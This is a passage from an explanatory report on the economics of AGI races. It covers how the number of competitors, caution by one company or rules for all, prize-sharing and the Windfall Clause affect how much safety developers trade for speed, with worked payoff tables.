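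The model also has a critical number of companies, above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and a disaster costs every company 300. The winner then expects to lose if the chance of disaster is above 25 percent. If that chance is 22 percent with three companies and 30 percent with four, adding the fourth company raises it past that threshold, and the winner expects to lose 20. But a company expects to lose 90 if a rival wins, so it would still rather win.

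Giving each company more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with two or three developers. Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

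Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of companies. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. He assumes that extra companies do not in themselves make AI more dangerous, so the whole increase comes from each company choosing to go faster.

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless competitor and is highest with two competitors. With more competitors, a small increase in one competitor's recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to add to the danger. However, his formula implies that three competitors face more pressure to be reckless than two if the most eager competitor would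 gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

Adding competitors doesn't always make a race more dangerous, but it does when they are close behind the leader or ignore more of the harm they might cause. These conditions seem likely in AI. The number of competitors may stay small even without a policy to limit it. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which every team pays for research but only the winner gets the prize, so only the most competitive teams find it worth entering. Even so, three competitors are enough for a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario.

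### One cautious company or a rule for all

A company that spends time on safety risks losing the race. This risk is smaller when its rivals are slower, so it can spend more time on safety. For this reason, UChicago Harris explains, a company that convincingly commits to moving cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals who expect the company to speed up later have no reason to slow down. A cautious government project to build AGI could have a similar effect on private companies.

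Gan's results are less encouraging. When one company holds back, its rivals are more likely to win. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also make them stronger contenders, for whom extra speed is worth more. Which effect is stronger depends on how the prize for winning compares with what each company keeps if it survives without winning. With three equal companies, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount, and speed up otherwise. With four, the threshold is eight times that amount.

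In Gan's main scenario, if one of three companies almost stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule imposing the same restraint on all three would reduce that chance to 6 percent. In Polborn's model, one company's caution achieves even less, because it affects the danger only if that company had been among the most reckless.

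The gap between 75 and 6 percent is the most explicit estimate of how much danger competition adds. It comes from comparing how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, companies accept another month if it lowers the cumulative risk by 0.25 percent, which makes up for getting their profits later. A racing company accepts it only if the risk falls by 8.3 percent. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the racing company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning.

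The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing to capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so competition adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. The ideal rule is also drastic, since it stretches the final approach to superhuman AI from 18 to 69 months. The best rule that delays AI by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

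Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies acting together would not choose it.

### When rivals can respond

In these models, each competitor chooses its level of care once, but real companies can change course every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that the firms can't affect. There is no danger as long as that knowledge is enough to keep the more capable firm's AI safe. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

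Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If the firms slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Both do better by slowing down if racing would carry a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10 percent a year.

A shared interest in pacing isn't always enough to prevent a race, since each firm could gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is intermediate, the firms may race or pace themselves, much as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, they pace themselves without a government forcing them to. A firm that pulls ahead knows that its rival will race to catch up, and the leader would rather pause than take on more risk. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favor pacing.

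Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases a product, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and the longer it can hide them, the more tempting this becomes. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance usually made a race safer, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. AI companies repeatedly decide what to train and release, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to them.

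Even this richer model leaves out the possibility that firms could speed up safety research or that customers would reward a safer product. The firms also agree on how dangerous AI is, as do the competitors in the other models. Real developers disagree, and the first model suggests that this matters because a team that underestimates the danger takes fewer precautions, which raises its score and makes it more likely to win.

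### How people behave in a race

There is little direct evidence of how much risk competition adds. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants act as the leaders of companies and states that are developing AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from several years of running the game. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but according to the paper, confident players were not clearly more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. The game can show participants how coordination might fail, but it can't establish how likely real leaders are to cut corners.

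In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe moves for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but a winner who had made them might lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

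In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose the safe move would have expected about 59 points each, and two who always chose the unsafe move about 7. Players still chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time, the same as in the 60 percent group. In the 10 percent group, they chose it 64 percent of the time. That modest difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

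The odds of an unsafe move more than doubled after the opponent made one. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind was significant in some versions of the analysis but not in others. People plausibly match a rival's recklessness, but one experiment with a £2 prize can't show that the heads of AI companies would.

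Every player had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much risk competition added. It did not test sharing either, because the outright winner always took the whole prize. A test of sharing would have to give losers in some pairs a larger consolation prize and make a setback hurt both players. No such experiment appears to exist yet, so the case that sharing would make competitors more careful still depends on theory.

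## How does sharing the prize change the incentive to race?

A promise to share the prize lowers what a developer gains by rushing, which may make the developer less likely to rush. The promise also insures every competitor against losing the race, and that insurance can be worth far more to them than the money it costs. But a developer might sign a sharing agreement for the insurance and rush anyway.

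### How large a share changes the game

In the earlier race for a prize of 100, a developer that rushes alone always wins but has a 30 percent chance of destroying the prize. If the winner has to give the loser a fraction s of the prize, a lone rusher expects 70(1 − s) instead of 70, and its careful rival expects 70s instead of nothing. If both make the same choice, sharing doesn't change their expected payoffs, since each is equally likely to win.

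| Loser's share | Both careful | One rushes | Both rush | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 each | 70 for the rusher, 0 for the careful one | 35 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 50 each | 56 and 14 | 35 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 50 each | 42 and 28 | 35 each | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 50 each | 28 and 42 | 35 each | Careful is always better |

If the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice when 70(1 − s) is less than 50, so s has to be above 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the rival rushes, being careful is better only when 70s is more than 35, so s has to be above one-half. The loser would then get more than the winner, and it is hard to imagine a company agreeing to that. A realistic promise can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the developers still have to trust each other.

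Sharing the prize also reduces how much developers need to trust each other. In the version of the race where each developer also loses 100 in a disaster, the confidence a developer needs in its rival falls from 78 to 47 percent if the loser of the race gets 20 percent of the prize, and to 31 percent if the loser gets 30 percent.

The effect of sharing the prize depends on who receives the money. If the winner gave it to strangers whom neither developer cared about, all the payoffs in the first row would shrink by the same proportion, and the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, in the model by Bova and colleagues, a pledge affects the developers' choices only by reducing their enmity.

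*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that one-half is the critical share when a rival is about to act. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and would cost each side 100 if it caused a disaster. Without sharing, going first beats going second once the prize is worth about 14, but the first to deploy expects to lose money unless the prize is worth at least 57. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". The cost of a disaster doesn't affect the lower value, because a developer would suffer the disaster whichever side caused it.

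If the second developer gets a share S of the prize, the value at which going first becomes worthwhile is I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deploying and π is the chance that the AI is safe. In the example, this value rises to 29 with a share of 25 percent and 71 with a share of 40 percent, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 50 percent. The suicide region disappears at a share of 43 percent. If a disaster did 1,000 in damage instead of 100, eliminating the region would take a share of 49 percent. The paper recommends setting the share higher than the formula requires, since nobody knows the true risk and waiting too long does less harm than a catastrophe.

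Smaller shares achieve more when companies can choose from a range of speeds. Gan does not model a sharing agreement, but in his equations, splitting half the prize equally among three companies has the same effect on their incentives as halving the prize, which is only part of what they compete for. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent and lengthens the final approach to superhuman AI from 18 to 29 months. Splitting the whole prize would lower the chance to 12 percent. This is twice the 6 percent under a common rule because each company would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it creates.

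### Why a small share may be worth a lot

The hundredth unit of wealth is worth less to most people than the first, but these calculations treat the two as equally valuable. Economists often assume instead that welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount of welfare.

A party with wealth of 1 and an even chance of gaining either 1,000 or nothing will end up with 1,001 or 1. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it would be equally happy with a certain gain of about 31, because the average of the logarithms of 1,001 and 1 is the logarithm of about 32. That gain is about 3 percent of the prize, although the gamble is worth 500 on average. Two such parties would each be satisfied with 31, leaving more than 900 to divide between them or give to others.

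In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler used graphs on a logarithmic scale to argue that enormous growth makes sharing easier. Suppose two parties start with 1 each. If their total resources grow by half and one party takes 90 percent, the other's share falls to 0.3. If resources grow a thousandfold, the other gets 200. The greedy party also gains little by insisting on 90 percent. An even split would already double its wealth about ten times, and taking 1,800 instead of 1,000 adds less than one more doubling. That gain would not be worth even a 10 percent risk of a conflict that reduced its wealth to 1 again. An essay with the same title adds that some wants can be fully satisfied, and that information goods can serve one person without leaving less for another.

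Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that someone who owned 10 solar systems could satisfy most personal wants as fully as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies. If a single winner with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1 percent, everyone alive could have 10 solar systems. Bostrom doubts that such a distant prospect would comfort competitors during the race, even though one slightly generous winner would seem to make a pledge unnecessary. He thinks owning shares in an AI company might reassure them more.

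Diminishing returns to wealth also lower the share needed to sustain mutual caution. If two developers value wealth logarithmically, start with 1 each and compete for 1,000, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium when the loser gets 1.5 percent of the prize, rather than 29 percent without diminishing returns. But the loser's share must still exceed one-half before caution is the best response to a rival that rushes, because a developer that also rushes has an even chance of coming first and will give up that chance only if coming second is better. With a 3 percent share, each developer must be at least 78 percent confident that the other will be cautious before it chooses caution itself, and a 10 percent share lowers that threshold to 45 percent.

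The 3 percent figure assumes the party's initial wealth is small compared with the prize. If that wealth were 100 instead of 1, the party would want about 232, or 23 percent of the prize, to give up the gamble. The logarithmic assumption also suits a company less well than a person, because an investor with small holdings in many companies can judge each one by its average return and might push their managers to do the same.

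### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Even a strong favorite can benefit from insurance before the race ends, but the winner has no use for it afterward. A party with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1,000 would trade that chance for a guaranteed payoff of about 501 or more, while its rival, with a 10 percent chance, would accept as little as 1. Both could gain from a deal, though the favorite could demand much better terms than in an even race.

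Competitors may have trouble agreeing if each believes it is the favorite. If both put their own chances at 90 percent, their demands add up to slightly more than the whole prize. Fear of disaster can make a deal possible. If they also believe a race has a 30 percent chance of destroying the prize, each will accept about 77. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, while the outcome is uncertain, even the current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. It also points out that rivals might copy, steal or independently rediscover a leader's AI, so a leader has reason to doubt it will stay ahead.

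A leader can gain from sharing even if it values every unit of wealth equally. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, without sharing, a state with an 88 percent chance of winning would pause while its trailing rival raced. If the winner promises the loser 20 percent of the value of victory, the formulas imply that the trailing state does slightly better by pausing too. Its expected payoff rises from 0.21 without sharing to 0.27, and the leader's rises from 0.51 to 0.73. The leader gives up part of the prize in return for a smaller risk of catastrophe and a better chance of winning. This assumes that it can hand over one-fifth of whatever makes victory valuable.

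### When the parties want something other than wealth

Some goods, such as being first to build AGI or having military superiority, are positional, meaning they are valuable only because others have less of them. Bostrom acknowledges that many of those involved want positional goods, and that no amount of wealth would satisfy this preference. If a developer cares only about rank, a transfer that leaves the winner ahead does not change its incentive to race. The shared risk of disaster may then be the only thing left to bargain over, and it is enough for restraint only if the developer fears disaster enough to turn the race into a stag hunt.

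Fear for a state's survival can remove even that basis for a deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, and that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse. Suppose victory is worth 100, while defeat and disaster are both worth −100. If its rival is careful, a state expects 0 from being careful and 40 from rushing. If the rival rushes, the state expects −100 from being careful and −30 from rushing, so it rushes in either case. Money would help only if it made defeat much less bad, and a state that expects to be conquered has little reason to think it would be allowed to keep the money.

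A winning state may also be reluctant to share the benefits. Bostrom expects a large enough gap in economic growth to create a gap in military power, so enriching a rival could strengthen its armed forces.

One reply is that winning the race may not let the winner dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps in capability, which theft could erase. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. If an AI lead brings great wealth but limited power, sharing the wealth can compensate the loser for more of what it would lose.

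Another reply is to share some influence along with the profits. Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy voting shares in the companies building AGI, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. He concedes that this would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects now, and expects it to reduce the urgency or scale of those projects only "at the margins". He thinks the rivals might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. States that fear each other may need to share power in ways that go well beyond owning stock.

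Someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to reflect a particular ideal may never have enough resources. Such a party would value an even chance of 1,000 as much as a certain 500, so insurance against losing the race would be worth nothing to it. It would gain from a deal to share the prize only because the deal made disaster less likely.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers an answer for parties of this kind. They might all value some of the same things, even if each would rather spend its own resources on something else. In Forethought's example, people who each fund a private project get a value of 1, but if all of them fund a project that everyone values, each gets 1,000. The parties could therefore gain more by agreeing how to use the prize than by agreeing how to divide it. This only works if their ideals overlap, and it offers little to a party whose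 main aim is to defeat another's ideals.

### When the parties disagree about the danger

The calculations so far mostly assume a 30 percent chance of disaster if someone rushes. A developer that expects a lower chance gives up less safety by rushing, so the loser's share has to be larger to make mutual caution an equilibrium. The last column uses the logarithmic example, with initial wealth of 1 and a prize of 1,000.

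| Chance of disaster the developer expects | Share needed if every unit counts equally | Share needed if welfare is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 44% | 21% |
| 2% | 49% | 44% |

Diminishing returns make sharing the prize much better at slowing a developer that takes the danger seriously, but help very little with one that doesn't. A skeptic may still want the agreement as insurance against losing. A developer that saw no danger at all would accept 31 instead of an even chance of 1,000, but it would keep rushing after signing unless the loser's share was at least one-half. Competitors may therefore happily sign a promise that does little to slow them down.

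A skeptical rival also undermines the argument that careful companies can restrain each other. Part of Fudenberg and Koh's case for pacing is that a company can pause alone and rely on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. The company can't rely on that wish if the rival thinks a disaster is impossible.

Developers can also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about who would handle it best. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra incentive to go first that comes from believing one's own AI is safer. Suppose a developer thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60 percent chance. If it would lose 100 in a disaster, it would expect going first to reduce its losses by 20. Even if the two split a prize of 100 equally and deploying cost 10, it would expect to be 20 better off by going first. Its rival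 may likewise believe its own AI is safer, and the premium grows as developers fear disaster more. The paper interprets public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of this reasoning.

Sharing safety methods would address this problem more directly than sharing money. If both developers used the best available precautions and could inspect each other's work, neither would have much reason to think itself safer than the other. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has an incentive to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

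Inspections can also make things worse near the end of a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a trailing developer that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. The paper recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, so that the trailing developer has less to lose by letting its rival finish.

### New entrants and weaker investment

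Sharing the prize may draw more companies into the race, because losers also get a share. Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of the harm. Three racing companies will accept another month of delay only if it reduces risk by at least 8.3 percent. If they split half the prize equally, that threshold falls to 4.5 percent. A fourth company would raise it to 5.8 percent, undoing about a third of the improvement, and having seven companies would undo all of it.

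An agreement could avoid this by naming the companies it covers before the race is decided, or by paying only those that had met a safety standard. Existing projects could also sell shares, so that an outsider who wants part of the gains can buy into one instead of starting a rival.

Investors may also put less money into AI if a winner has to share. When evenly matched companies share only with one another, each one's expected winnings stay the same, since it can expect to receive as much as it pays. The return on spending more to get ahead falls, which is the purpose of the agreement. But investors in the favorite would expect less, and if the money went to the public, investors in every company would expect less. They might respond by cutting safety research along with everything else.

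Bostrom's proposal avoids part of this problem because investors pay for their shares in advance, so spreading the gains widely also raises money for development. That could be a drawback if the aim is to slow the race, because a well-funded project can buy more chips as well as do more safety work, and owning a share of the profits doesn't oblige anyone to choose safety.

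## Would self-interested companies sign a pledge to share a windfall?

A sharing agreement can make a race safer only if companies sign it. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues made cheap to sign by having a company owe very little unless AI made it richer than any company in history. Bova and colleagues later calculated that companies in a dangerous race could gain from signing even if they had to pledge the whole prize, provided they valued the causes receiving the money fairly highly. No AI company appears to have signed the clause.

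### How the Windfall Clause would work

The clause would be a contract between an AI company and a separate body that distributes the money. What the company owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest 1 percent as the point where profits become a windfall, and they illustrate the payments with this schedule:

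| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets. A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would pay nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent on the next 0.9 percent and 20 percent on the rest, or about a tenth of its profits in total. In the proposal's example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would give away $488 billion. A company would always keep part of any extra profit, so it would have no reason to hold its profits down.

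When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits exceeded 0.1 percent of world output. Apple's were about 0.06 percent. According to *The Windfall Trust*, a late 2024 project page from the Future of Life Institute, the most profitable company was still several hundred billion dollars short of the 1 percent mark. The small payments below that mark are meant to get the company used to paying, let the recipients build an organization while the sums are modest, and provide evidence a court could later use to find that the company had intended to be bound.

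O'Keefe and colleagues describe three possible recipients. A fund run by experts could pay for whichever projects did the most good per dollar. A trust could make everyone alive an equal beneficiary. An "AI for Good" fund could apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. To guard against corruption, they suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant and barring them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries.

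### Why directors might agree

Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but they expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

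O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that commitment costs about $650 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, which would have been absurd pay for running such a small company, but nobody could have counted on that payout in 2005.

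This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. By the same method, a company with a 20 percent chance of owing the same amount ten years from now would face an expected cost of about $340 billion. The companies most likely to win the race therefore have the weakest legal justification for signing, as well as the most to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly call the project time-sensitive because a company that expects a windfall is less likely to sign.

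Once a company had signed, its shareholders would probably have three years to challenge the decision. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return. English courts are less likely to do so, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student, recommends that the recipient always give the company something in exchange.

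Signing could also help a company win goodwill from customers and attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. A more important reason to sign may be fear of what governments would do otherwise. A company that made trillions while AI put many people out of work would probably face demands to tax or seize its profits.

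There is a small precedent for a company offering to share a windfall out of self-interest. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor refused the check because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

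Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed, since those could offer a higher return. The companies willing to share would then be less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in shares that rank behind those of new investors, but accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

### What has happened since 2020

As of March 2023, Larks knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for a windfall pledge (*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, 2023). In *The Intelligence Dividend* (2026), the product manager Jason Valenti proposed a permanent public royalty on AI. Introducing the idea on a forum, Valenti wrote that the Windfall Clause had "mostly sat on the shelf".

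OpenAI has come closest to making such a pledge. It had capped its first investors' returns before O'Keefe and colleagues published their full report. When it restructured in 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI, according to Nolan (2025). That is a lot of money, but the amount would not grow if OpenAI earned a much larger windfall.

Some later work has focused on who should receive the money. The Future of Life Institute has been designing a Windfall Trust, a fund that would give everyone on Earth a share and pay the most economically vulnerable first. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Having a ready-made recipient of this kind would not give companies a new reason to pay.

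Other proposals rely on governments. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes an Anthropic plan that starts with wage insurance and capital accounts, and adds new taxes and something like a universal basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the top AI companies to hand over stock under a 50 percent levy, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Senator Bernie Sanders Proposes Wealth Fund to Benefit Americans from AI Profits* (2026). Neil Rimer, an Anthropic investor quoted by Valenti, expects redistribution whether or not the industry volunteers.

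A threat like Sanders's could make a voluntary pledge more attractive, but only if signing would prevent the levy. No contract between a company and a charity can stop a legislature from taxing the company. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the pledge to block taxation, and they tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the pledge.

### How a pledge changes the race

Bova and colleagues describe a pledge with two numbers in their version of the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. The donation enmity, d, is how much the companies dislike seeing the money go to the agreed causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If d is 0.25, a company values a donated dollar at 75 cents.

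Suppose the winner's AI turns out to be safe. The winner keeps 1 − τ and values the donation at τ(1 − d), for a total of 1 − τd. A loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e), where e is the enmity between companies, and also values the donation at τ(1 − d). Because the donation is worth the same to both, winning is worth (1 − τ)e more than losing.

A company that cuts its safety to get ahead weighs this gap against what it would lose if it won and then caused a disaster, which is 1 − τd. The pledge therefore affects its choice in the same way as a fall in enmity from e to

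e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With an enmity of 0.5 and no pledge, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.4. If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.25, enmity effectively falls to 0.29. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.7 without tempting its rival to overtake, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 30 percent.

The next table averages over all the leads that two companies might have, with a maximum capability (μ) of 2, an enmity of 0.5 and a d of 0.25. It assumes the companies sign before they know their capabilities and learn them during the race.

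| Pledged share | Value of a safe win | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.46 | 21.3% | 0.590 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.29 | 13.6% | 0.648 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0% | 0.750 |

Each company does better with a larger pledge, even though it would rather keep the money than donate it. Without a pledge, a safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. With a 50 percent pledge, it is worth 0.875 and 0.625. The average is 0.75 in both cases, so the expected payoff rises from 0.578 to 0.648 only because disaster is less likely.

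O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would require a company with profits of 2 percent of world output to pledge roughly 10 percent of them, and a 10 percent pledge lowers the risk by less than two percentage points. Even a company with profits of 10 percent of world output would give away only about 18 percent of them. The schedule would have to be far steeper to make the race much safer.

### Why a company might pledge everything

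If the winner must give away the whole prize, neither company is better off winning than losing. Both take full precautions, no disaster happens, and each gets 1 − d. In the example, a company without a pledge expects 0.578, so it prefers a full pledge to none if d is at most about 0.42.

A partial pledge can be worse for a company than either a full pledge or none. If d is 0.41, a company expects a payoff of 0.590 with a full pledge, 0.578 with none and 0.570 with a half pledge. With a half pledge, the company loses more through unwanted donations than it gains from the extra safety, while a full pledge removes the danger altogether.

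Companies should be more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous. A full pledge always gives them 1 − d, however bad the race would have been without it. The alternative gets worse when there are more companies or when they have more to lose from a rival's victory:

| Race (μ = 2) | Chance of disaster without a pledge | Expected payoff without a pledge | Highest d at which companies accept a full pledge |
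|---|---|---|---|
| 2 companies, enmity 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.578 | 0.42 |
| 5 companies, enmity 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.329 | 0.67 |
| 2 companies, enmity 1 | 41.7% | 0.292 | 0.71 |
| 5 companies, enmity 1 | 67.2% | 0.066 | 0.93 |

With five companies and an enmity of 0.5, a company would sign even if it disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. In the most dangerous race, it would sign if it had even a slight preference for the donations over a disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to get signatures, since everyone would be worse off if the negotiations then failed.

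The model leaves out the risk that a sharing agreement will discourage investment. It treats each company's capability as fixed, so a company that agrees to give away its entire prize still has as many researchers and chips as before. Bova and colleagues argue that a windfall is a remote possibility, so pledging it would barely reduce a company's expected income. That is plausible for a company with a large ordinary business, but less so for one whose investors are betting on AGI.

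### What if a company only cares about its own money?

A pledge to pay strangers gives a purely self-interested company no reason to take more care. Its d is 1, so effective enmity does not change. If both companies pledged half the prize, the chance of disaster would stay at 22.9 percent and each company's expected payoff would fall by half, to 0.289.

Such a company might still sign to gain goodwill and recruit more easily. But it would get those benefits whether it won or lost the race, so they wouldn't make it more careful. If the donation merely replaced a tax the company expected to pay anyway, signing would cost it nothing, but its incentives in the race wouldn't change either.

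A pledge makes the race safer only if the people who run the companies care about the recipients. Many AI researchers and executives say they want the technology to benefit everyone, and some might well value a dollar for humanity at more than 58 cents, though their investors might not. Bova and colleagues show how companies would behave at each value of d but do not measure d for any real company.

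The simplest way to interest a selfish company in a pledge would be to pay the competitors themselves. Suppose two companies care only about their own money, so that enmity is 1, and they agree to split the prize equally. Each values the shared pool at 0.5, so d is 0.5, well below the limit of 0.71 for that race. Each would expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.292. But Larks, who considers investors in all AGI companies as possible recipients, thinks the arrangement would probably violate antitrust law.

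### Who chooses the causes

Larks argues that a badly designed pledge could make the race more dangerous. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a company is entitled to a tenth of its profits. If the company has to give half its profits to charity and the chief executive chooses the charities, he or she can spend only 5 percent of the profits privately but controls another 50 percent. Someone with strong political views might prefer that. The heads of rival companies, meanwhile, would see a competitor spend trillions on causes they might oppose.

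The model assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally, which would no longer be true. Suppose the companies pledge half the prize, the winner values donations to its chosen causes at 0.9, and the loser values them at 0.2. A safe outcome is then worth 0.95 to the winner and 0.35 to the loser. Effective enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the chance of disaster rises from 22.9 to 28.3 percent.

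Executives at the losing companies could also lose money under a pledge. Many of them own shares in rival companies through investment funds, so they already get a little of a rival's profits. A pledge would redirect part of that money, and the winner would decide where it went.

Larks suggests that all the companies agree on the same recipients in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues' three designs would partly achieve this, since each would pay a body that the company doesn't control. But executives might strongly influence that body when they set it up, so rivals would have reason to insist on a recipient that no single company had designed.

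### Getting everyone to sign

Even if every company wants the pledge, each may prefer to let the others sign. A company that hasn't signed keeps the whole prize if it wins, and still benefits from the donation if a signatory wins. Extending the model to a race in which only one company signs gives these expected payoffs for a company deciding whether to pledge half the prize, with d at 0.25:

| Company's choice | Rival signs | Rival does not sign |
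|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| Do not sign | 0.658 | 0.578 |

Each company does better by not signing, whatever its rival does, so the companies face another prisoner's dilemma over whether to sign the pledge meant to make their race safer.

Bova and colleagues propose to solve this with an assurance contract, in which no pledge takes effect until all the competitors have signed. Some crowdfunding campaigns work similarly, collecting money only if enough people promise to contribute. A company can no longer benefit from a rival's pledge without making its own:

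| Company's choice | Rival signs | Rival does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.648 | 0.578 |
| Do not sign | 0.578 | 0.578 |

A company that signs now loses nothing if its rival refuses, and it benefits if the rival agrees. Signatories also won't lose investors to companies outside the agreement, because the pledge takes effect only once every company has signed.

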